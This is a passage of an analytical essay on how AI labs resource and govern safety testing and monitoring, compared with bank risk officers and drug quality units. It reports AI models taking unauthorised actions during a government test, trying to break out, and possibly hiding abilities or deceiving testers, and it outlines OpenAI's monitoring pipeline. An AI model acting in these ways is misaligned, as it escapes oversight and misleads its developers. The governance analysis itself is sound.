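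Anthropic's experience only partly fits this pattern. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused some training for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. But Anthropic had started moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in early April. Gizmodo notes that this was around when it decided not to release an earlier Mythos model publicly because of its hacking abilities. A frightening test result can apparently free up staff without an accident, at least if executives believe it.

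### Monitoring is not safety research

OpenAI's new monitoring begins with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token. If they find something worrying, they pass it to AI investigators that use more compute and read the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

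OpenAI estimates that this uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. The monitored compute includes only work in which a model is producing output. It excludes the compute that a reinforcement learning run uses to adjust the model afterwards, as well as plenty of other research that involves no tools and falls outside the new rules. The 20% is therefore not a fifth of the company's research chips, or a late fulfilment of the 20% it promised Superalignment.

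Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips for research, and 30,000 of them are running models that the rules cover. Monitoring then needs another 6,000 chips, or 6% of the research total. If the rules cover only 10,000 chips' worth of work, monitoring needs 2,000. The 6% would match the share that Anthropic reported for safety research in July 2026, but all 6,000 chips would be used to catch models as they try to break out. None would be free for research into why models try to break out, or how to train one that doesn't.

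Monitoring has a budget advantage over safety research. Its compute grows automatically with the training it covers, and a capability team that wants to start a run has to accept the monitoring, while a safety team has to argue for its experiments every quarter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra cost, so the company has to cover it with its own chips and money. This gives everyone at the company who is short of compute a reason to want monitoring to use less of it.

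OpenAI was much vaguer about research. It said it was "continuing to invest aggressively" in alignment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was also increasing the compute for understanding how its systems reason and act. Altman told TIME that a significant amount of compute and a significant number of researchers had moved to alignment research and monitoring. He gave no numbers and didn't separate research from monitoring, so the increase might have gone almost entirely to monitoring. By OpenAI's own account, most of the chips taken off Astra went to work on other models in the week after the restrictions, which is another reason for caution.

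Security can also compete with safety research. Anthropic called its April reorganisation a company-wide effort "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". Such an effort could take colleagues and chips away from a researcher who studies hidden aims in models, even as the company truthfully reported spending more on preventing harm.

### Whether the gains last

Much of what the labs did that summer was temporary by design. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams stopped developing new features and that each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria". Such criteria help keep managers from ending the work too early, but they also imply that most of the engineers will return to their previous work. By the time Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described the training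 pause, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed.

The isolated test environments and the monitoring software should last longer, because removing them would take a deliberate decision, but they will still need upkeep. A detector trained on the tricks of this year's models may miss those of next year's models, just as TD's scenarios missed Zelle, and the engineers who could update it will be in demand elsewhere.

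Commercial pressure was already strong during the pause. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, cites reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that it was growing much more slowly than Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The full commercial cost would therefore come months after the break-in, when fewer people were thinking about it.

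Altman accepted in September that putting more weight on safety would have a downside. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said it would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. That motive is real, but it depends on public attention. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, was more doubtful about restraint by one company. In comments that eWeek repeats, he said that everyone in the race has an incentive to work "at breakneck speed" and that slowing down voluntarily worsens a lab's position.

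Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection also applies to budgets. OpenAI's executives have no recurring inspection to plan for, as drug plant managers do with the FDA. In August, safety and alignment jobs received priority in the move into secure environments, but that priority ends when the last job has moved.

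## To whom the head of risk or safety reports

Once an emergency priority runs out, a safety team must again ask its boss for chips, so it matters who the boss is. A reporting line is the chain of people who set a team's budget, evaluate its head and can dismiss her. It usually also determines whether the board hears from her directly or through someone else's summary.

Suppose the head of testing at a lab wants 2,000 chips for a month to find out whether a new model hides some of its abilities. She reports to the executive who promised customers that model by June. He can refuse the chips, give her a poor review and leave her doubts out of his report to the board. Even if he never would, she knows that he could, and she may ask for only 500 chips instead. If the board has to approve her pay and dismissal, he can still refuse the chips, but he will find it much harder to punish her for complaining.

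### What the bank rules protect

Article 76 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive, adopted in 2013, requires a bank's risk management function to be independent of the businesses it checks and to have "sufficient authority, stature, resources and access to the management body", meaning the board. Supervisors can't measure stature exactly, but the requirement covers a familiar problem in which a risk chief has the right title and is ignored.

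The rule applies to banks of all sizes, in proportion to what they do. A small bank can make a senior person with other duties its head of risk if those duties don't conflict with the role. Only significant banks need a separate risk committee of non-executive directors. A 2024 amendment, which member states had to apply from January 2026, extended the protection against removal to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

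The closest American equivalent comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It wrote "heightened standards" for large banks after the 2008 crisis and formalised them in 2014. The version in force in late August 2026 covers banks with at least $50 billion in assets.

| What the reporting line controls | EU directive | OCC heightened standards |
|---|---|---|
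| Rank | Independent senior manager responsible for risk | One level below the chief executive |
| Dismissal | Non-executive side of the board must approve in advance | Board or its risk committee approves |
| Pay | Remuneration committee or non-executive directors oversee it | Board or its risk committee approves it every year |
| Access to the board | Direct, where necessary | Unrestricted |
| Resources | Board must ensure that they are adequate | Risk unit should keep the staff it needs |

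The OCC standards also bar any executive who runs a front-line unit, such as a trading or lending business, from overseeing the risk function. Under the standards, risk managers whose assessment of a material risk differs from the chief executive's should tell the board or its risk committee. Because this is part of the job, a risk chief can more easily take a disagreement to the board and is less likely to be resented for it.

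The protection in the table's last row is the weak one. The American standards protect the risk chief's job and salary but don't expressly give the board a vote on her department's budget. A chief executive could keep her in the job on a good salary but give her half the staff she needs. The European wording is stronger, but "adequate" is open to wide interpretation.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards*, which took effect in January 2025, require the head of internal audit to judge whether she has enough resources to carry out her plan. If she doesn't, she must tell the board what effect the shortage will have and how she intends to deal with it. A bank's board might hear, for example, that the audit department will not examine the payments business this year, which is much harder to ignore than a request for six more auditors.

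A rule like this would have required someone at TD Bank to tell the directors that the bank was not monitoring most of its transactions. A lab could copy the rule at almost no cost by having its head of safety send the board a quarterly list of the tests and experiments she dropped for lack of compute. Directors might read the list and do nothing, but they could not claim later that nobody had told them. The rule works only if the head of safety knows what she should have asked for and is willing to write it down.

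### A shrinking rule in the United States

The American protections may soon cover far fewer banks. In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight (OCC, 2025). Several of these banks belong to the same groups, so the number of banking organisations would fall from 31 to five. The OCC also asked whether it should rescind the standards altogether. The published text still contained the $50 billion threshold in August 2026.

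The OCC's main reason for the exemption is that it considers the standards too prescriptive. It argues that boards spend time on required procedures that they could spend understanding the bank's actual risks, and that banks would design better arrangements themselves. It would still expect exempted banks to manage risk properly, and could still apply the standards to a smaller bank in extraordinary circumstances. A separate Federal Reserve rule also requires chief risk officers at large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, to report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive.

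TD's two American banks had about $434 billion in combined assets when regulators capped their growth in 2024, so they would fall below the new threshold. Their case can be used as evidence against the standards as well as for them, because TD's main American bank was large enough for the OCC's standards to apply throughout the years when it held its monitoring budget flat. However, the standards protect the chief risk executive, and TD's failure was in the anti-money-laundering department, which had its own chief.

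Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told bank examiners in August 2026 to focus on material financial risks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts this with the earlier focus on process and documentation. A reporting line is a matter of process, so examiners will probably find it harder to criticise a weak one before the bank has lost any money.

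### Whether stronger risk officers reduce losses

Two studies of the 2008 crisis provide the best-known evidence. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), uses an index to measure the strength of the risk function at 74 large American bank holding companies. The index covers whether each company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. Including pay is sensible because a company can give someone a title without spending anything. The index also covers the banking experience of the board's risk committee and how often the committee met.

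Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a company's shares fell on its worst 5% of trading days. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a stronger risk function in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

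That index measures the chief risk officer's influence more than whom she reports to. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) tested the effect of the reporting line in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, using a sample of 372 American banks. They compared share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008, controlling for factors such as the board's size and independence and the chief executive's shareholding. Banks did significantly better if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, including board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. Few American banks had a chief risk officer who reported directly to the board at the time, so the finding probably rests on a small number of banks.

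Banks whose risk chief reports to the board may lose less in a crisis because careful banks are more likely to choose that arrangement. Suppose half of all banks are careful and lose 10% in a crisis, while the other half are reckless and lose 30%. If four-fifths of the careful banks and one-fifth of the reckless ones have a risk chief who reports to the board, the banks with that arrangement will lose 14% on average and the rest 26%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from how careful the banks are, since the reporting line has no effect in this example.

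Aebi and colleagues studied a single crisis, so they had little protection against this. Ellul and Yerramilli could do more because they followed the same companies for sixteen years. Their result held when they compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of constant differences between companies. It also held when they used a statistical method that allows for past risk influencing how a company sets up its risk department.

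The estimate could still mislead if a company's character changes. A new and more cautious chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the worst loans in the same year, and the benefits of both would appear to come from the promotion. The estimate can also understate the benefit if a bank hires a powerful risk officer because it is about to take bigger risks.

Appointing a risk chief may not do much good on its own. A third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), examined 157 large American banks over roughly the same years and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to use more of the new, riskier derivatives. Pernell and colleagues suggest that this happened because many of the new risk officers saw their job as raising returns, and because managers elsewhere in the bank became less watchful once somebody else was responsible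 for risk. This is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli, whose index gives the highest scores to banks where the risk officer is highly paid and backed by a capable committee.

Better evidence would come from banks that changed their reporting lines because a rule made them. The OCC may soon provide some. If it raises the threshold, about 30 banks will be free to demote their risk chiefs, and researchers can compare those that do with those that don't. But the banks would be choosing, so the selection problem would remain. Comparing all the exempted banks with the eight still covered would be cleaner, but those eight are so much larger that the difference in size might hide any effect of the reporting line.

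On balance, the studies support giving a head of risk the combination of senior rank, good pay and a direct reporting line to the board. They can't be used to estimate how much a bank would gain by changing only the reporting line. They are even weaker evidence for an AI lab, because a bank's losses show up in its share price, whereas the harm from a dangerous model may fall mostly on people outside the lab.

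### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse's chief risk officer sat on the executive board, and its directors had a risk committee. The bank still lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021, when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. A special committee of the bank's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to find out why, and the bank published the firm's report that July.

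Archegos managed the fortune of one investor, Bill Hwang. It used swaps, under which a bank held shares and passed their gains and losses to Archegos for a fee. Archegos put up a deposit, called margin, against its losses. If the shares fell by more than the margin and Archegos had no money left, the bank bore the rest of the loss. Credit Suisse earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020.

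The bank's measurements detected the risk. In 2020 they showed that Archegos's potential exposure, an estimate of what the bank might lose in a bad market, was many times the client's $20 million limit. A committee that reviewed troublesome clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and did not discuss it again until March 2021. Staff proposed a new kind of margin that would rise with the risk, but Archegos kept putting off the conversation. Between 11 and 19 March, while its proposal went unanswered, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion, most of it gains on the swaps, and Archegos defaulted the following week.

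Paul, Weiss blamed the people in both the business and the risk department who saw the warnings and failed to act on them. It found no fraud and did not think the bank lacked the necessary controls. The risk department had lost experienced staff, and the bank had not invested enough in replacing them. The chief executive and the chief risk officer apparently did not learn that Archegos was a problem until the week it collapsed. The risk chief's position among the top executives therefore did not help, because nobody lower down had brought the matter to her.

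A lab could easily reproduce this. Its head of safety might have a standing invitation to the board, while an analyst three levels below her watches a model fail the same test every week, tells the team that trains it, and accepts their promise to fix the problem by the next version. A rule that a repeated failure is escalated automatically after, say, ten days would help that analyst more than any change to the head of safety's title, and so would having staff senior enough to insist on a fix.

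### OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026

OpenAI moved its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo obtained by WIRED that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement, reporting to Glaese. OpenAI had made a similar change less than two years earlier (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

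Glaese in turn reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint. The newsletter is thin support, but the claim fits her research title, and Chen announced the change. If it is right, and Chen answers to Sam Altman, OpenAI's head of safety systems is three levels below the chief executive. The OCC standards would put that position one level below. Chen is also one of the two people who rank every research project for compute, so a safety request that Glaese can't meet from her own budget would go to Chen, who has to weigh it against the core roadmap.

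A dispute about a second change began in August. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed the report. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added the denial to its own story, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

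The two accounts largely overlap. The Financial Times said that OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but the accounts disagree about whether those people still make up a team.

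Whether a Preparedness team has its own head matters for the budget. The head can request compute for all of the team's work and is responsible for responding if a new model looks slightly more dangerous in three fields at once. Without a head, Jain has to combine the findings while running the rest of safety systems. If the risk leaders sit in teams with other work to do, their staff and compute could shrink a little each quarter without anyone announcing a cut.

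The turnover around Jain makes this harder, because a safety researcher who spends six months persuading her boss that an experiment deserves a large run has to start again when the boss leaves. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several people who had left safety and related work by mid-August, including Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at the company less than a year. Sandhini Agarwal left in July. She had led safety teams and in 2025 chaired the Safety Advisory Group, an internal risk-review committee. Joshua Achiam led the Mission Alignment team until OpenAI closed it in February 2026, and Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reports that he resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke.

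OpenAI has a route to the board through its Safety and Security Committee. The three dismissed safety researchers addressed their open letter to the committee, among others, "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked for well-defined internal procedures so that staff would know what they could say to outsiders. They could write so openly partly because they had already lost their jobs. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any rule requiring the committee to approve the pay or removal of the head of safety. That requirement is the part of the bank standards that protects a head of risk who is still in the job.

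### Integration and separation

The argument for putting safety inside research is mostly that it gives safety staff more time to act. Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had shortened greatly. A separate team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can do little except ask for a delay, and it usually won't get one. Researchers who work alongside the people training the model can see early versions, notice if the model has begun to deceive its testers, and change the training while that is still easy.

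Integration can also help safety teams get compute. A vice president who controls both budgets can move compute from research to safety in an afternoon, with no flex request. Glaese built her career in alignment, so she presumably wants to. Superalignment had its own name and leaders and a public promise of compute, but it still ran short because nobody who controlled compute supported it.

But Glaese now has two jobs that will sometimes conflict. A late model damages her record as a research executive at once, while a danger that her testers miss may go unnoticed for a year. That gives her an incentive to put the schedule ahead of testing, even if she means well, and her successor may come from the side of the department that trains models. The OCC standards avoid this conflict by keeping front-line executives out of the risk function altogether, and the department that trains the models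 is about as front-line as any at a lab.

The two arguments apply to different kinds of work. Alignment research and safeguards go into the model or the product, so the people who work on them need to be close to the people who build it. Dangerous-capability testing and monitoring produce judgements that may embarrass the builders. It would make sense to leave the first group in research and have the testers and monitors answer to someone just below the chief executive, whose pay and dismissal would need board approval. OpenAI has put all of these teams under one vice president.

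Putting testers in a separate group has drawbacks. The lab would have to staff two groups from a small pool of qualified people, and the testers would lose the informal access that comes from sitting in the same department. The lab would therefore have to write down which versions of a model the testers can see, how early, and how much compute they get to examine it. Otherwise the testers, though independent, will know very little about the model.

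### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has focused mostly on the top of the reporting line. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

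The founders control most other votes. According to the filing, a company owned by the seven cofounders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Only one of the five classes of stock was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, the president, chairs it.

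The trust's power has always had a limit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a supermajority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that investors could terminate the trust by a supermajority vote. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not much like a safety body.

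The trustees are several steps removed from a researcher who wants chips. They choose directors, the directors can replace the chief executive, and the chief executive decides who divides the compute. Trustees who thought the safety teams had far too few resources could threaten to change the board, but that would be a drastic response to a dispute about next quarter's experiments. The arrangement helps indirectly by making it harder for outside investors to remove an executive who spends money on safety. It gives much less protection if the founders themselves decide to spend less.

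Anthropic's lower-level reporting lines look more like OpenAI's than the trust would suggest. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties included making sure work under the policy had enough resources and telling the board about serious breaches. Both duties are close to those of a bank's risk chief. But the officer in 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI's Superalignment team for Anthropic, would report to Kaplan.

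Kaplan's two roles would break the OCC's rule about front-line executives. They also gave Leike a boss with a founder's standing and a say over research, which is roughly what Superalignment lost when Sutskever stopped coming to work. A safety team may well get more compute from this arrangement than from an independent risk officer who controls none. But the team would have to rely largely on Kaplan to give an honest hearing to bad news about a model he wants to release.

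### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no board of its own that could oversee risk as a bank's risk committee does. Demis Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, who reports to Alphabet's directors, and they also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and robotaxis. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind's leaders sought a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology.

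The most detailed public description of the safety teams' own reporting lines is a 2024 post, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. In it, the company's researchers wrote that their team worked on catastrophic risk from future systems and belonged to a larger safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan. They named Shane Legg, a cofounder and the chief AGI scientist, as their executive sponsor, and said the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. DeepMind also has internal councils that review safety questions, but executives sit on them, and no outside body appears to have a say in who leads the safety teams or what those leaders earn.

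The team grew that much in a year when Google was pausing other research for lack of chips, which suggests that a well-placed sponsor can add substantially to a team's headcount. The post gave no figure for compute, so the growth is evidence only about headcount. Legg has the standing of a cofounder, as Sutskever did at OpenAI, and no published rule requires Google to find the team another sponsor if he leaves.

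## The power to block a release

Even with a good sponsor, a safety team has to ask for compute. An oversight team is in a stronger position if it has release authority, the formal power to block a product, batch or model, because having too few checkers then delays everyone else's work.

Suppose a drug factory makes 20 batches a week, each worth $500,000, and can't sell a batch until a quality reviewer approves it. A careful review takes 20 hours, so one reviewer clears two batches a week and the factory needs ten reviewers. If a budget cut leaves it with eight, four batches a week pile up, and after ten weeks the backlog is worth $20 million. Two more reviewers would cost perhaps $300,000 a year, and the sales director will want to hire them at least as much as the quality director does.

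But the company can also shorten the reviews, which is cheaper than hiring. If reviewers spend 16 hours on each batch instead of 20, eight of them can clear all 20 batches. The power to block a release therefore brings in resources only if something stops the company from making reviews less thorough, and much of drug manufacturing law exists to do that.

### What American law gives a quality unit

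A federal rule, 21 CFR 211.22, requires drug makers in the United States to have a quality control unit. The current text, in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, gives the unit the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels, in-process materials and finished drugs. The unit can also review production records to make sure that there were no errors or that any errors were fully investigated, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019). It must approve or reject drugs that contractors make for the company as well.

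The rest of the rule, which FindLaw's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* reproduces, requires that the unit have access to adequate laboratory facilities and that it approve any procedure or specification affecting a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A production manager therefore can't loosen a test on his own. The laboratory requirement is the rule's closest equivalent to a guarantee of compute for a safety team. It sets no budget, but an inspector can check whether the instruments exist and who is using them.

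### One batch, from test to release

Suppose a company makes a batch of 500,000 tablets that should each contain 10 milligrams of a drug. The specification, which the company had to agree with the regulator before selling the product, allows an average of 95% to 105% of that amount. A chemist tests a sample and finds an average of 93.8%.

She and her supervisor first look for a laboratory mistake. If she diluted the sample wrongly, they can document the error, discard the result and test again. If they find no mistake, under FDA guidance they should treat the 93.8% as a real result and widen the investigation to the factory floor. Investigators then check the weights of the ingredients, the blender's settings and any other batches that might share the fault.

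The whole file goes to the quality unit. Part 211, the eCFR rules on making finished drugs, requires the unit to review the production and laboratory records before any batch leaves, and requires the company to reject a batch that fails its specification. The factory can sometimes reprocess the tablets under an approved procedure, but the reprocessed tablets must also pass the tests. If they fail, or if the batch can't be reprocessed, the company destroys all half a million tablets.

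The guidance is strict about repeat tests because they give a bad batch more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a bad batch has a 10% chance of passing any single test. If the laboratory can test it five times and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Inspectors call this "testing into compliance". An AI lab can fool itself in the same way if it tries several versions of an evaluation and relies on the most reassuring one.

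### The Qualified Person

Before a batch of tablets can go on sale in the European Union, one named person has to certify it. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people, requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. She needs a relevant university education and practical experience in testing medicines. She certifies in a register that the manufacturer made and checked the batch according to the law and the terms of the product's authorisation. If the batch comes from outside the EU, she generally also has to make sure that a laboratory inside the EU has tested it again, unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country.

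A Qualified Person who resigns has leverage that Jan Leike did not have when he left OpenAI. If she is the only one at her plant, the plant can't certify another batch until it replaces her, and it has to tell the authorities immediately that she has left. Her employer therefore has a commercial reason to keep her reasonably content.

Her independence has limits, though. The manufacturer pays her, and it can look for someone less strict. She also can't repeat every test, so she relies on records that other people prepare. If the company gives her forty files on a Friday afternoon, she may check little more than whether they are complete before she signs.

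### Watching for side effects after the sale

At drug companies, the power to hold back a batch does little for the staff who look for side effects, because patients have already taken the drugs by then. A backlog of unread reports from doctors doesn't stop any sales. The EU therefore requires companies to provide resources for this work.

The same directive requires a company that sells medicines to have a qualified person responsible for drug-safety monitoring, who lives and works in the EU. This person sets up and maintains the system that collects reports, looks for patterns and alerts regulators. The company must pass on reports of serious suspected reactions within 15 days. A 2012 implementing regulation also requires the company to have enough competent, trained staff for this work and to give the responsible person enough authority to influence how the system performs. The European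 Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its annual EU turnover for breaches involving medicines that the EU authorises centrally.

Someone has to enforce this duty. In June 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that British inspectors had found about 80,000 reports that Roche, the Swiss drug maker, had never assessed for possible side effects. The reports came from a support programme for American patients and included 15,161 deaths, though the patients' illnesses may have caused some or all of them. A later review found that the missing reports didn't change the balance of benefit and risk for the medicines. But Roche had kept selling the drugs without assessing the reports, so it could not have known this at the time.

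Monitoring at an AI lab has the same weakness. If Anthropic's reviewers fell a month behind on the transcripts its monitors flag, the models would keep running unless a rule required stopping them. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for clearing serious alerts is such a rule, at least on paper.

### Where the veto breaks

Some drug companies have a quality unit that lacks the power the law requires. Inspectors at one plant noted, in findings that FDAnews reproduces, that the unit's written duties left out its authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream, an anaesthetic, and approved both its manufacturing and quality records, so one person had done what was meant to be a double check.

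A company that doesn't fix such problems may get a warning letter, which the FDA publishes. When a letter faults the quality unit, the FDA commonly demands a plan to give the unit the "authority and resources to effectively function", and asks how top management will supply resources when problems emerge. The company then has to explain its staffing to an agency that can also hold up approval of its new drugs.

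Senior quality staff can also lack authority over the site where the problems are. Cheryl Eckard, a global quality assurance manager at GlaxoSmithKline, went to the company's plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico, in 2002 after the FDA had criticised it. She found problems that included different tablets mixed in the same bottles, and urged the company to stop shipping. The plant's own quality unit had the legal power throughout to reject every one of those batches, but the company kept shipping and dismissed Eckard in 2003. In 2010 a subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs, and the company paid $750 million, of which Eckard received about $96 million as a whistleblower.

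Pressure to pass a batch can come from patients' need for the drug as well as from money. In late 2022, FDA inspectors visited a plant in India where Intas Pharmaceuticals made roughly half of the American supply of cisplatin, a basic chemotherapy drug. They described a "cascade of failure" in the quality unit's oversight and found bags of shredded records. Intas stopped production, and American hospitals rationed the drug for much of 2023. A quality manager deciding whether to block a batch of such a drug has to weigh a possible defect against the certainty that patients will go without it. She might persuade herself to approve the batch, and sometimes that would be the right decision.

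### Personal liability

American law tries to counter this pressure by making executives personally liable. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore food warehouse. Park had told subordinates to deal with them. The Court held that under the federal statute covering food and drugs, an executive with the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation can be guilty of a misdemeanour even if he didn't intend it. His defence is to show that he was powerless to prevent it. Park was fined $250, but in 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives to three months in prison each after a salmonella outbreak.

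Personal liability makes most sense when it reaches the people who control the money. An executive who refused a quality director's request for staff will find it hard to argue that he was powerless. A Qualified Person, by contrast, is liable for what she signs. EU countries can discipline her and suspend her from the role, which gives her a good reason to refuse a doubtful batch and an argument that a manager will find hard to counter. But her liability does not extend to the manager who left her without enough help.

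Prosecutions are rare, so most executives can reasonably expect never to face one. Liability can also drive good people away. If a lab made its head of testing personally liable for every model it released but provided only 500 of the 2,000 chips needed for testing, sensible candidates would turn the job down.

### Who decides at the AI labs

The labs' safety frameworks, which set out how they promise to handle dangerous models, leave the release decision with executives. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The chief executive also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and decides how much to spend on carrying out the framework. The group can't hold up a launch by withholding its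 advice, since leaders can decide without it. In OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse decisions. This could stop a reckless launch, but only if directors learned of the problem in time and were willing to overrule the chief executive on a technical judgement.

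Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives the release decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and also ensures that the policy is properly resourced, a combination of duties familiar to a quality director. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are told about a risk report after it is approved. They must approve it themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers already posing similar risks.

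The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a review before the external launch of any model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. Internal governance bodies judge whether the argument for the model's safety is good enough.

| | US drug batch | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A laboratory available to the quality unit | Staff, plus outsiders when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Staff, with outside review of some risk reports | Staff, plus some outside testers |
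| Who decides | The quality unit | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can overrule a launch | Nobody in production can overrule a rejection | The board | The board and trust must approve in one special case | No outside body, apparently |
| Does missing testing stop a launch? | Yes | Automated tests are compulsory, deeper ones optional | No fixed list of tests | Review is compulsory above a danger threshold |

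In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Sam Altman had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Even with full access, the assessors would be more like inspectors than a quality unit. They can embarrass OpenAI by publishing their findings, but under the framework the chief executive still decides whether to launch.

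### When testers run out of time or chips

Suppose the head of testing needs 2,000 chips for 30 days before a model's release. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs $3.6 million. With only 1,000 chips, the tests take 60 days, and if each day of delay costs the lab $10 million in sales, the extra 30 days cost it $300 million. Any sensible executive would give her all 2,000 chips if she had a firm veto over the release. Without that veto, he can give her 1,000, keep the launch date and settle for half the tests.

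OpenAI seems to have come close to the second arrangement with GPT-4o in 2024. The Washington Post reported that the company fit its main safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. A year later, The Decoder relayed reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews further. OpenAI replied that automated testing struck "a good balance". That may be true, since a good automated test can cover in an hour what took people a month. As with the reviewers who spent 16 hours on a batch instead of 20, the time alone doesn't show whether the check got worse.

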